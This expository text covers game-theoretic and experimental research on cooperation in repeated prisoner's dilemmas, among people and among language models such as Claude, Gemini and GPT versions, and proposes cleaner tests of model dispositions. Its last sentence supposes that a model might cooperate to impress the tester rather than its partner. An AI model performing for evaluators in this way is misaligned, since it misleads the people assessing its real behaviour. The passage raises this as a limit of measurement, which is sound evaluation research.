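A count of past defections doesn't distinguish a player who exploited a cooperator from one who punished a defector. Heller and Mohlin therefore compare it with three other kinds of information about a partner's past rounds: whether there was a conflict (at least one player defected), both players' moves, or the partner's move only in rounds where the other player cooperated. The table shows where cooperation can be an equilibrium if players see at least two past rounds.

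| T, R, P, S | Partner's moves | Conflicts | Both players' moves | Partner's moves against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, −5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 3, 1, 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9, 3, 1, −7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

Information about conflicts fails in the running example because punishment spreads too fast. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, and each later punishment takes 3 from the defector, so deterring defection requires at least ⅔ of a punishment per defection on average. But the conflict also appears in the victim's record, so the victim is punished too. Each defection therefore leads to at least 4/3 new ones, and defection takes over. When S is −5, a punishment takes away 8 points, so a quarter of a punishment may be enough. Counting the punishment of both players, each defection then leads to only about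 half a new one, and the chain dies out.

Seeing both players' moves doesn't solve the problem. In the running example, at least two thirds of the players seen defecting against a cooperator would be ordinary players who had been punishing somebody. Mutual defection would be a worse sign, because it usually involves a committed player. Players would therefore have more reason to punish a partner who had defected against a defector than one who had defected against a cooperator, so the deterrent would disappear.

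Hiding what a player did to defectors removes this difficulty. Suppose that in the running example a player who visibly defects loses 2.25 points in later rounds. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, for a net loss of 0.25. Defecting against a defector gains 1 point with no later loss, because nobody will see it. A player therefore does best to defect if the chance that the partner defects is above one fifth, and to cooperate otherwise. So players want to punish partners with bad records and reward those with good ones. Heller and Mohlin prove that players can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma with this information.

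The same kind of record works for all payoffs, but the players' strategies depend on the payoffs. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) also finds that records based on both players' actions can support more outcomes than records of a player's own actions alone.

### A few bad apples

Better information can't always sustain cooperation in a large group. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suppose that each player has a small, independent chance of being a bad apple, who always defects. Players meet at random and choose their moves without knowing whom they are facing. As the group grows, rational players defect almost all the time in every Nash equilibrium, however patient they are and even if they see everybody's past moves.

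Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, extend the result to games in which players can reward or punish particular individuals. It depends on whether the bad apples' action is population-dominant. An action is population-dominant if anyone who takes it always gets more than the average payoff in the group, by at least

c × the share of players who do something else,

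where c is a positive number. The argument for their theorem has four steps.

1. A rational player who imitates a bad apple gets what a real one would get if the group contained one more bad apple.
2. In a large group, one more bad apple hardly changes the odds of any outcome.
3. Rational players must therefore earn almost as much as bad apples, or they would imitate them.
4. Bad apples earn more than the average whenever other players act differently, so in equilibrium hardly anybody can be acting differently.

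If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is within

(1 − z) × b × (1 + c)/c × Δ

of what it would be if everybody acted like a bad apple. Here z is the chance that a player is a bad apple, and b is the most that one player's switch away from the bad apples' action can change the group's total payoff. Δ measures how much one extra bad apple changes the odds. If z is 1%, Δ is about 0.13 in a group of 1,000 and 0.013 in a group of 100,000.

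### Why rewards fail and fines work

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main example is a public good. Suppose a player who works loses 1 point and produces 3, which are shared equally among all the others. If everybody works, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets nothing. Players can also send each other money, but 1% of every payment is lost.

Shirking and sending nothing is population-dominant. A shirker shares in what the others produce without doing any of the work. The others can reward workers, but the money comes from within the group, so it can't raise the others' average payoff, and the small loss on each payment lowers it.

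The group could instead threaten to stop working permanently if too many players shirk in the first round. In a group of 20 where each player has a 1% chance of being a bad apple, it could stop after one player shirks. The other 19 are all rational 83% of the time, so a patient player can expect about 1.65 points a round from working and almost nothing from shirking.

In a group of 1,000, about ten players will be bad apples, so the threat to stop working has to allow for them. If the group stops only when there are more than ten shirkers, a player who works can expect about 1.15 points a round, because work continues 58% of the time. A player who shirks can expect about 1.36, because work still continues 46% of the time and the shirker gives up no points to work. The highest limit that deters shirking is eight, but bad apples alone would exceed it two-thirds of the time. With 100,000 players,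 the limit would have to be about 670, but there would be about 1,000 bad apples, so work would almost always stop. The theorem shows that no cleverer scheme avoids this in very large groups.

Suppose the group can fine each shirker 2 points. A shirker then gets about 1 point a round and a worker about 2, so shirking is no longer population-dominant. Rational players prefer to work no matter how many bad apples there are. Fines work because they lower a shirker's payoff below the average without lowering everyone else's as much.

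Players can use a similar punishment in the prisoner's dilemma if they recognise their partners. They can defect against a known defector, who then gets 1 a round, and cooperate with each other for 3 a round. If everybody's moves are public, patient rational players can identify themselves by cooperating in the first round and then cooperate with one another.

Recognition is less useful when players see only what their own partners do, because news of a defection spreads slowly. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, find that cooperation fails even with visible identities if (1 − δ)√N grows without limit, where N here is the number of players. A community can avoid this by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then give up some opportunities to trade. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show that noise creates a similar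 limit. Cooperation is impossible if the information per player about past actions is much too small relative to the discount rate.

In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a player who helps loses C, the partner gains B and every other player gains X. Refusing to help anyone is population-dominant if X > (B − C)/2, and they conclude that cooperation then fails in large groups. This doesn't follow if X stays fixed as the group grows. The probability that one more refusal is decisive falls only with the square root of the group's size, whereas the loss if everybody stops helping grows in proportion to the size, so the threat to stop becomes stronger in larger groups. This doesn't happen with the public good, because the most that each player can receive from the others' work stays at 3 points a round.

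### Adding reciprocators or a reliable payer

In a two-player game, a small chance that a player is a reciprocator can sustain cooperation for most of the game, because the other player responds to anyone who acts like one. In a large group, one player who acts like a reciprocator has almost no effect on what the others do. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their theorem still holds if some players are committed to other strategies, so a few reciprocators can't sustain the public good as long as every player also has a fixed chance of being a bad apple.

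An outside employer may be able to pay the members of a group to work even when they couldn't pay each other to do so. Suppose a rich employer pays each worker more than the cost of working, and everybody knows that the employer is rational. Rational players then work in equilibrium. But if many separate employers share the payments, and each might be committed to paying nothing, the same argument applies to the employers. In a large enough population, hardly any of them pay and hardly anybody works.

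## How people and language models play

If Kreps and colleagues are right about games with a known last round, people should cooperate early, defect near the end, and cooperate for longer when they think the other player is more likely to be a reciprocator. Economists have tested this on people since the early 1990s, and researchers now run similar games with language models.

### What people do in ten rounds

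In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) compared people who could build a reputation with people who could not. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Another group changed partners after every round, for 200 rounds. In two more groups, the partner might be a computer program playing tit-for-tat, and the experimenters varied how likely this was. People cooperated more when they were more likely to face the program, as the theory predicts.

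But people in the group that changed partners every round also cooperated, even though they had no reputation to protect, and their cooperation did not fade over the 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of people are altruists who already tend to cooperate when they arrive at the laboratory.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) looked at individual players as well as averages in *Cooperation without Reputation*. The payoffs for T, R, P and S were 1,000, 800, 350 and 0 points, and more points meant a better chance of winning a dollar. Thirty people each played two ten-round games, cooperating in 52% of rounds in the first game and 57% in the second. Forty people who met a new partner every round cooperated in 38% of the first ten rounds and 22% of the next ten.

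In the ten-round games, cooperation stayed above 50% up to round 9 and then dropped to 14 choices out of 60. The late drop resembles the predicted pattern, but the theory has trouble explaining why cooperation lasted so long. A rational player who cooperates in round 9 gives up 200 points and gains 650 extra points in round 10 only if the partner is a type who will still cooperate then. So the player must put the chance of such a type at 200/650, or about 31%. If the prior chance is much lower, a partner's cooperation can raise it that far only if many rational players have already defected. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculate, cooperation starts at almost 70% and falls below 10% by round 5.

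Only 3 of the 30 pairs played as this equilibrium requires, but the test was strict. A pair failed if either player cooperated after a defection or in the last round, though a real tit-for-tat player could do both, depending on how its partner played.

### Longer games and more experience

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and reported a new one. In two-round games hardly anybody cooperated in round 1, and in four-round games few did. In games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation in round 1 rose as people gained experience. In most of the experiments, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level.

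Perhaps people just find long backward inductions too hard. Embrey and colleagues have another explanation, which is that a longer game makes cooperation worth more while the cost of trying it stays the same. Suppose both players can choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, and let p be the chance that the partner chooses grim trigger. Over N rounds of the running example, grim trigger earns 3N against itself and N − 1 against a defector. Always defecting earns N + 4 and N. Grim trigger is therefore better when

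p(2N − 4) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2N − 3).

| Rounds | Chance of a grim-trigger partner that makes cooperating worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | never enough |
| 4 | above 20% |
| 8 | above 7.7% |
| 10 | above 5.9% |

In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues compared a shorter and a longer game whose payoffs made this critical chance equal. In the running example, eight rounds with P raised from 1 to about 1.73 would have the same critical chance as four rounds with the usual payoffs. Cooperation in round 1 was similar in both of the experiment's games, so the number of rounds seems to matter mainly because it changes how much cooperation is worth. It plays the same role in the grim-trigger proof.

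Earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues report that in an experiment by Selten and Stoecker, the round in which people planned to defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4 on average. Andreoni and Miller, however, found that the first defection came later with experience. Embrey and colleagues found the same two changes in all the data. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but with practice they learn to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on, which removes many early defections. They then start defecting in gradually earlier rounds. The payoffs and the length of the game determine which change shows up in the averages.

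This slow drift looks more like learning than a single equilibrium. A player who has seen partners defect in round 9 plans to defect in round 8 of the next game. The drift doesn't rule out the reputation theory, since people could also be learning that reciprocators are rarer than they had thought. In simulations based on the choices of individual subjects, the drift was often so slow that some cooperation remained even after a great many games.

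### Cooperation without a reputation to protect

Cox and colleagues used the sequential game described earlier, which has a unique equilibrium, to prevent second movers from maintaining a false reputation for playing tit-for-tat. The second movers first played a series of ten-round games, and their new partners in later games could see how they had behaved. A second mover who had cooperated for a while and then exploited a partner near the end was clearly not a tit-for-tat player. Once that is common knowledge, backward induction implies that neither player should cooperate in any round.

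Cooperation was, if anything, higher when the histories were visible. A cooperative history made first movers more trusting, but a bad history did not make them less so. Cox and colleagues explain this with a model in which each player privately guesses when the other will stop cooperating and tries to stop just before. These guesses produce early cooperation and late defection even if nobody is a reciprocator or thinks that anybody else is. In the running example, if both players have cooperated so far, a player does better to wait another round before defecting if the chance that the other will still be cooperating in the next round is somewhat better than even.

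In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty investigated why people cooperate. Subjects played five-round games in which the payoffs started at 2,600, 2,000, 1,200 and 200 units and shrank by a fixed factor after every round. In the version where they shrank fastest, each round's payoffs were a quarter of the previous round's, so exploiting a cooperator gained two Canadian dollars in round 1 and less than a cent in round 5.

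Selfish players should never cooperate in that version, whatever they believe about their partners. Defecting in round 1 gains at least 600 units, while exploiting a cooperator in all four remaining rounds would earn only about 465 more than mutual defection.

People cooperated anyway. When payoffs shrank faster, they cooperated less in round 1 but more in round 5. The second result is the telling one. A player who gets a fixed amount of satisfaction from mutual cooperation will defect while there are two dollars to be made, and cooperate once the temptation is less than a cent. An altruist who values the partner's payoff at some fraction of their own would not change in this way, because everything the altruist cares about shrinks together. Chakraborty estimated the shares of four types from the whole pattern of choices:

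| Type | What the player values besides money | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nothing | 40–49% |
| Efficiency-seeking | A fixed bonus when both cooperate | 36–45% |
| Altruistic | A fraction of the partner's payoff | 6–20% |
| Duty | A fixed bonus for cooperating, whatever the partner does | 1–4% |

The efficiency-seekers closely resemble the players in the second model of Kreps and colleagues, which also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. If Chakraborty's estimates are right, the theory therefore gives a weaker guarantee of cooperation for the most common cooperative type among his subjects than for tit-for-tat.

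### If the types are real

The reputation theory can account for cooperation between strangers and in last rounds if some people really are cooperative types. Everyone else would then have a reason to believe that a partner might be one, so the prior would no longer be an arbitrary assumption. Andreoni and Miller found that people's beliefs about how many altruists there are may well match the actual number.

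In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people during play what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, and people expected play to develop differently in games with and without a known last round. Their beliefs about their partners' strategies also varied a good deal from person to person, whereas in the original theorem the prior is common knowledge.

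It is less clear whether there are enough real types. Cooper and colleagues counted anyone who cooperated more than half the time in their one-round games as an altruist. By that measure 12.5% were altruists, well below the 31% that a rational player needs in round 9. Chakraborty's 36–45% would be enough, but many of his efficiency-seekers may cooperate in a last round only when the stakes are tiny. So real types can explain some of the cooperation that a purely selfish model leaves out, but probably not why it stayed above one half until round 9. They also don't explain why first movers kept trusting partners with a record of exploiting people.

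Another explanation of late defection is that people can look only a few rounds ahead, so they cooperate until they can see the end. This explains only part of the evidence. As Chakraborty points out, anybody can see the end in the last round, so short-sightedness can't explain why some people cooperate then.

The other explanation is error. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people play games that may end after any round against robots they know use grim trigger, so they have no uncertainty about their partner's type. Some still defect after a run of cooperation, perhaps betting that the game is about to end. Others cooperate after they have defected, which gains them nothing because the robot never cooperates again after a defection. The researchers attribute part of this to inattention. Similar mistakes probably explain some of the odd histories in the other experiments.

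### Language models over ten rounds

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games and stated the length in the prompt. The strongest models faced only fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in four of the rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
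|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso describes three patterns in how language models play. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates more than half the time in the last round, compared with the 10–20% he gives as the usual rate for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in most rounds but always defects in the last. GPT-5 Nano defects in almost every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit any of these patterns and falls about halfway between the first two.

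The averages need careful reading because they combine ten kinds of game, only four of them prisoner's dilemmas, and the strongest models played each combination of game and opponent just once. The curves also depend on the opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated, but only 4.5% after a partner defected. Much of the fall in its cooperation after round 1 must therefore be a response to programs that defect. A tit-for-tat program that ignored the round number would probably produce a similar curve, with no special drop at the end.

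Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building of Kreps and colleagues. The comparison fits only if the player is already fairly sure of facing a reciprocator, since cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best reply to tit-for-tat. If the player gave a reciprocator only a small prior probability and the partner was probably rational, we would expect some defection before round 10.

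The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have released others since. The figures may not apply to those later models, because cooperation rates have changed considerably between versions. Across successive small OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

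### One-shot games and four ways to change them

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which selfish play leaves everybody worse off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, and each was told to maximise its own points. When a game lasted a single round, all of them except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

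Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in several ways. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the reputation versions, partners changed every round, but each model could see its new partner's recent history. The fuller version also showed the histories of earlier partners. With mediators, a model could let a third party choose its move based on which other players had also delegated theirs. With contracts, the models agreed to payments that depended on their moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

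In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when models with higher payoffs became more common in a simulated population.

| Version of the game | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.23 | – |
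| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, rational players can reach full cooperation in equilibrium in any of the changed games, though the result is somewhat weaker for the shorter histories. In practice, results varied widely. Contracts did best on average but spread the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. In the reputation versions, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good reputation was of little use.

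Selection made repetition much more effective, because models that did badly against reciprocating partners became rare. This is closer to the evolutionary results than to the theorem, because selection changes the mix of players rather than their beliefs.

Changing the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to how the models played the repeated game. The models may still take the future into account, because in this prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance is at least 0.5. Every value tested was above 0.5, so a rational pair could have cooperated in all of these games. Comparing 0.3 with 0.8, which fall on either side of that threshold, would be more informative.

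### People playing with GPT-5.2

In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played seven games each, most of them with GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and after every round there was an 80% chance of another. People who could not chat with the model cooperated in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. Pairs of people who chatted every round did slightly worse than people paired with the model, though by the last three games the gap in people's own cooperation was no longer statistically clear.

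GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every group, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Tit-for-tat described the model's play best. The people without chat were therefore playing against a reciprocator, but Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of them still followed a strategy of always defecting. Playing against a reciprocator doesn't help people who don't expect reciprocation. Some people in this group did learn to expect it by playing, and the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

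When players could chat, the strategy of always defecting almost disappeared. Crandall and colleagues had found a similar effect with S#. In the new experiment, however, the group without chat played in Birmingham, while the groups that chatted with the model played in Lancaster. The student populations are similar, but location could explain a little of the difference.

The estimates suggest that when people could chat every round, they mostly copied a human partner's moves but often cooperated unconditionally with the model. Anwar and Georgalos warn against overinterpreting this difference, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating all produce the same moves if nobody defects.

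### Strategy or habit

The same difficulty affects every cooperation curve for a language model. Suppose two programs each play ten rounds of the running example with a cooperative partner. One follows a fixed rule of returning cooperation until the last round and then defecting. The other assigns a high probability to its partner being a reciprocator, computes the best reply and makes the same moves. No number of ten-round games with such a partner would tell the two programs apart. We could look up the rule for a designed program such as the Bayesian Reciprocator, but nobody wrote down a language model's rule for this game.

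The models' explanations also don't show whether they are acting out of habit. Gemini 3 models write about trust until round 9 and about defecting in round 10, but a model acting out of habit could write the same words. In CoopEval, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, which the instructions had told them to care about.

GPT-5.2 defected in CoopEval's one-round games but opened with cooperation in the repeated games with people, so it doesn't cooperate everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also defected in one-round games, yet it cooperated in about a third of Affonso's last rounds, where it had just as little to gain from cooperating. It may have done so because those rounds followed nine others, or because only CoopEval told the models to maximise their points.

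A better test would vary only the information the model has about its partner, much as Andreoni and Miller did with people. Suppose the experimenters tell the model, truthfully, that its partner is a program. With probability ε the program plays grim trigger, and otherwise it always defects. The two play N rounds with the payoffs from the running example.

- If the model opens with cooperation, it can earn 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2 from the grim-trigger program by defecting only in the last round. From the other program it gets N − 1.
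- If it opens with defection, it gets N + 4 or N.

Opening with cooperation raises the expected payoff if ε(2N − 2) > 1 − ε, or ε > 1/(2N − 1). This threshold is about 5% in a ten-round game and 33% in a two-round game. A model that cooperates for strategic reasons should therefore open a ten-round game with defection when ε is 1% and with cooperation when ε is 20%. It should open a two-round game with defection at both values. A model that opens with cooperation out of habit would do so in all four cases.

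A model might also miscalculate the expected payoffs. To check, the experimenters could offer it the same payoffs and odds as a choice between two lotteries, with no partner. They should also use unfamiliar payoffs, because the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in every model's training data, and run the test both with and without an instruction to maximise points.

In another version, the partner's moves are fixed before play begins, and the model receives them one round at a time. Its choices can't change those moves, so a model that only maximizes its own points should defect in every round. If the model can correctly state that the moves are fixed but still keeps cooperating in response to cooperation, that is good evidence of a disposition to reciprocate.

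A model might cooperate to impress the tester rather than its partner. The test would still miss this kind of strategy, because changing the odds about the partner would make no difference and the cooperation would look like habit.
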